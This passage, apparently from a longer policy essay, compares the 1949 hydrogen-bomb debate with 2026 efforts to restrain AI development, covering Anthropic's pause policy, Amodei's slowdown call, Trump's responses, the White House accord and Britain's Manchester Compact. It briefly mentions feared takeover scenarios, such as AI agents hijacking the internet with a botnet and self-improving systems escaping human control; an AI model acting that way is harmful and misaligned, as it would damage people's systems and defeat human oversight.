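The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised the October 2025 statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

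Neither condition mentions a rival. A government that adopted the prohibition on its own would be making much the same promise that the committee's majority recommended, and one that adopted it by treaty would be closer to what Fermi and Rabi proposed. Leaving that choice open probably helped Bannon and Rice to sign the same text, but a government would have to make it at once and also find a way to check compliance.

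The safety condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build, whereas Nitze put it on the Super's opponents in 1949. Nobody could meet the condition at present. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A prohibition adopted now might therefore last a long time, especially if Amodei is right that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them.

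Any treaty would also need to define "superintelligence" carefully. In September 2026 Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. Under that usage, the statement's prohibition on superintelligence would cover all AI.

### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's pause policy came closest to the unconditional renunciation of 1949. In 2023, without waiting for competitors to promise the same, the company committed to stop training more powerful models if they outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision in November when they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

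Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would "change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. Acheson said something similar about disarming by example. The argument is fair if the danger comes from the industry as a whole, but much weaker if the danger is an accident in the company's own laboratory, which a pause could prevent even if every competitor carried on. A promise to pause only if rivals do gives no protection against such an accident, because a company with a dangerous model could keep going until the others agreed to stop.

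On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, though he wrote that progress would "still seem fast". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, divided the plan into three steps and pointed out that Anthropic had committed only to the first, admitting outside evaluators, while the other two were requests to everyone else.

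The first answers were friendly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They were already under pressure from their own profession. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

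The companies could agree quickly because they had not yet settled how much to slow down or who would measure the slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned within days that putting the idea into practice would be harder. Competitors that jointly set the pace of their products may also break antitrust law.

The companies have made more progress on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Anthropic, the leading company, acted first and demanded nothing in return, and OpenAI, its main rival, then did something similar. This is a small success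 for restraint by example, although letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a capability, and the evaluators cannot set the pace of development.

In November Amodei turned to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a generally slower pace. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An American law could bind all the American companies at once, which would deal with the front-runner problem inside the country, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

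### How much time a lead can buy

Simple arithmetic shows how far a leader can slow down alone. Suppose that it is *m* months ahead, that both sides normally advance at the same speed, and that the leader slows to a fraction *s* of that speed while its rival carries on. Then:

- months until the rival catches up = *m* / (1 − *s*)
- delay to the leader's progress by that time = *m* months

If a leader with a six-month advantage slows to half speed, the rival catches up in twelve months. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six. Either way, the leader delays its next models by six months, and after that the rival's speed determines how fast the most advanced models improve. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so a company or country that is only a few months ahead cannot gain that much time alone.

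This assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. Oppenheimer thought that Soviet work was imitative, and a rival in AI that learned mainly from the leader's models would also slow down when the leader did, making the delay longer than *m*. How much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones is therefore an important question for anyone considering a unilateral slowdown, as the independence of Soviet work was in 1949.

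A larger lead gives a country more time, as the Panel of Consultants argued in 1952. On AI, Trump also thinks the United States is well ahead, but he has drawn the opposite conclusion from the panel's.

### Trump's answer

Trump responded the day after Amodei's essay. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to address the risks.

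He was firmer on 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Three days later he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026).

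In 1952 Nitze had also preferred a lead over the Soviet Union to an agreement with it, but largely because he expected Moscow to break the agreement. Trump's reported objections do not depend on Chinese cheating, so better verification would not be enough to change his answer, even if American inspectors could examine every chip in China.

His claim that winning would reduce the risks makes sense if the main danger is a hostile country with better AI. It makes less sense if the main danger is developers losing control of their own systems, because the winner is likely to face that danger first.

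Trump also doubts the danger, and has compared the warnings to "hoaxes" such as climate change. The Super's supporters never dismissed the danger of their weapon. McMahon wanted it because he believed it could destroy a country, so he and Conant could at least agree about what it would do. Someone who thinks that uncontrolled AI will never happen has little reason to give up anything to prevent it, whatever China does. American opponents of restraint can therefore reject an agreement without considering its terms.

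The administration has made a more serious argument, that limits on AI could mean losing its benefits. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He urged free-market countries to build on one another's work. The possible loss of benefits is a good reason to keep any limit narrow, but a weaker reason to refuse all limits.

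### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia among the signers. The companies each promised internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the accord, "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

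Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. But the accord sets no limit for them to enforce. An auditor could find a company's controls working perfectly while the company built AI that could improve itself. Zuckerberg and Huang had been playing down fears of runaway AI, and could sign without changing their minds. Amodei said afterwards that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

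The accord could still be useful later, because a company with independent auditors is easier to regulate. Truman's order of January 1950 was also modest on paper, but officials soon turned it into an all-out programme. The White House accord could likewise lead to stricter rules, but only if the government wants them, and that same day Trump had ruled out limiting development.

### What Beijing has said

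Chinese leaders have sounded more willing to accept limits. Xi has said AI must develop under human control. On 26 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said all parties could "strengthen exchanges, discuss in-depth and seek consensus" as the technology developed. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

China does not offer to give anything up in any of these statements. A country that is behind also has an interest in slowing the leader, so American officials have some reason to discount them. Beijing is meanwhile courting other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). If that means China is releasing more downloadable weights, no later agreement could recall them.

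Before the summit, each government saw the other as the obstacle to cooperation on safety, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). The two had nevertheless just held their first dialogue on AI. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, though Beijing did not immediately confirm this. Such a channel might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it gives officials a place to raise other matters, but it does not limit either country's AI.

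Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI. Washington and Beijing have still gone further than Washington and Moscow did in 1950, when, as far as Bundy could discover, neither government ever asked the other about an alternative to the hydrogen bomb. But neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly named a capability that it would forgo if the other did too. So no one has tested whether Xi means what he said, just as no one tested Stalin's intentions, and a specific offer would be the easiest way to find out.

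### The Manchester Compact

The British government wants to broker an agreement between more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies, including the United States and China, that Britain will chair in 2027.

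*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

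The Compact starts with disclosure and checks, like official American policy in 1952 and unlike Bush's test ban. It names no training run, capability or use of AI that governments would forbid.

But the aim of keeping control could require a great deal of restraint if governments took it seriously. Burnham warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control". If the AI Security Institute is right that nobody can yet show how to control much more powerful systems, a government that promised always to keep control might sometimes have to stop a company from building one. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion in public. Leaving it unstated may make the Compact easier for governments to sign, but when a company is ready to build such a system, they could disagree about what they promised.

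A White House official had already said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Burnham could try to avoid this objection by relying on existing institutes, and he has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. But a compact without American support would leave out the government with the most power over the leading companies.

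The timetable is also slow. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) puts the Manchester summit in November 2027, fourteen months after Amodei warned of what AI agents might be able to do within six to twelve months. In CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham says that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". If Amodei and Burnham are right about the pace, governments could be signing principles after the event they hoped to prevent. They could act sooner on a narrower matter, such as the reporting of serious incidents.

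### Preparing without a threshold

Some critics reject the idea of a decisive threshold but still take AI's risks seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that AI may automate AI research but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks a computer can verify and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

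Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a similar view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Prospect called important but much less hyped than the warnings of forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo. In their view, much of what AI does, for good or harm, depends on whether organisations adopt it and how much authority they give it. The Super differed in that it could destroy a city without civilian institutions adopting it first. If they are right about AI, negotiators who spend years on a limit to its capability may neglect decisions that matter more, such as whether to let AI agents run a payment system.

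AI can harm organisations that have not adopted it. In November attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. The botnet that Amodei fears could also harm organisations that do not use AI. Kapoor and his co-authors could reply that such attacks are a reason to build resilience, and the British government partly agrees. It has ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and plans to make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

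Resilience has a great advantage over every offer of mutual restraint because it requires no one else's consent, and it can be pursued alongside such an offer. If better defences halved both harms in the earlier break-even model, *B* and *d*, the required chance of compliance would stay the same and a mistake in either direction would do half as much harm. Resilience would be a poor substitute for restraint only against a danger that no practical defence could reduce. Kapoor and his co-authors disagree with the signers of the superintelligence statement in large part over whether AI poses such a danger.

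### Restraint in public

In 1949 only a few dozen people knew what the General Advisory Committee had recommended. Bethe had to make his case in a classified letter, and Bundy blamed secrecy for much of the failure to consider an agreement. The AI debate is almost entirely public. Amodei published his proposal on his website, and the President had to answer it the next day. Burnham had the AI Security Institute publish the letter that had alarmed him, and Coxon could denounce two companies by name.

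Publicity has produced more proposals and faster answers. It may also have helped bring about the White House accord, since Trump's meeting with the executives was meant to show Americans that he was addressing their fears. So far it has not produced a limit on what anyone may build. This suggests that Bundy blamed secrecy somewhat too much, and that a public debate in 1950 might have led to the same decision. The comparison is rough, because Truman faced a hostile Soviet Union that had already tested an atomic bomb, while Trump was answering companies that had asked to slow down.

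The public also does not always object to AI for the reasons experts do. Many Americans are angry about data centres, which they blame for higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland and water, and some communities have tried to block them. This opposition could slow American AI development, but the slowdown would be unilateral. Nobody would have designed it to make AI safer or offered it to China in exchange for anything.

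Open debate can make agreement harder in ways that the secret talks Dean wanted in 1949 would have avoided. A leader who has told voters that he will never slow down finds it harder to accept a limit later, and a rival may treat a public offer as propaganda. Trump rejected guardrails in public the same week that American and Chinese officials were quietly discussing them. Those talks have produced only the incident channel so far, but they can continue without either president announcing a change of mind.
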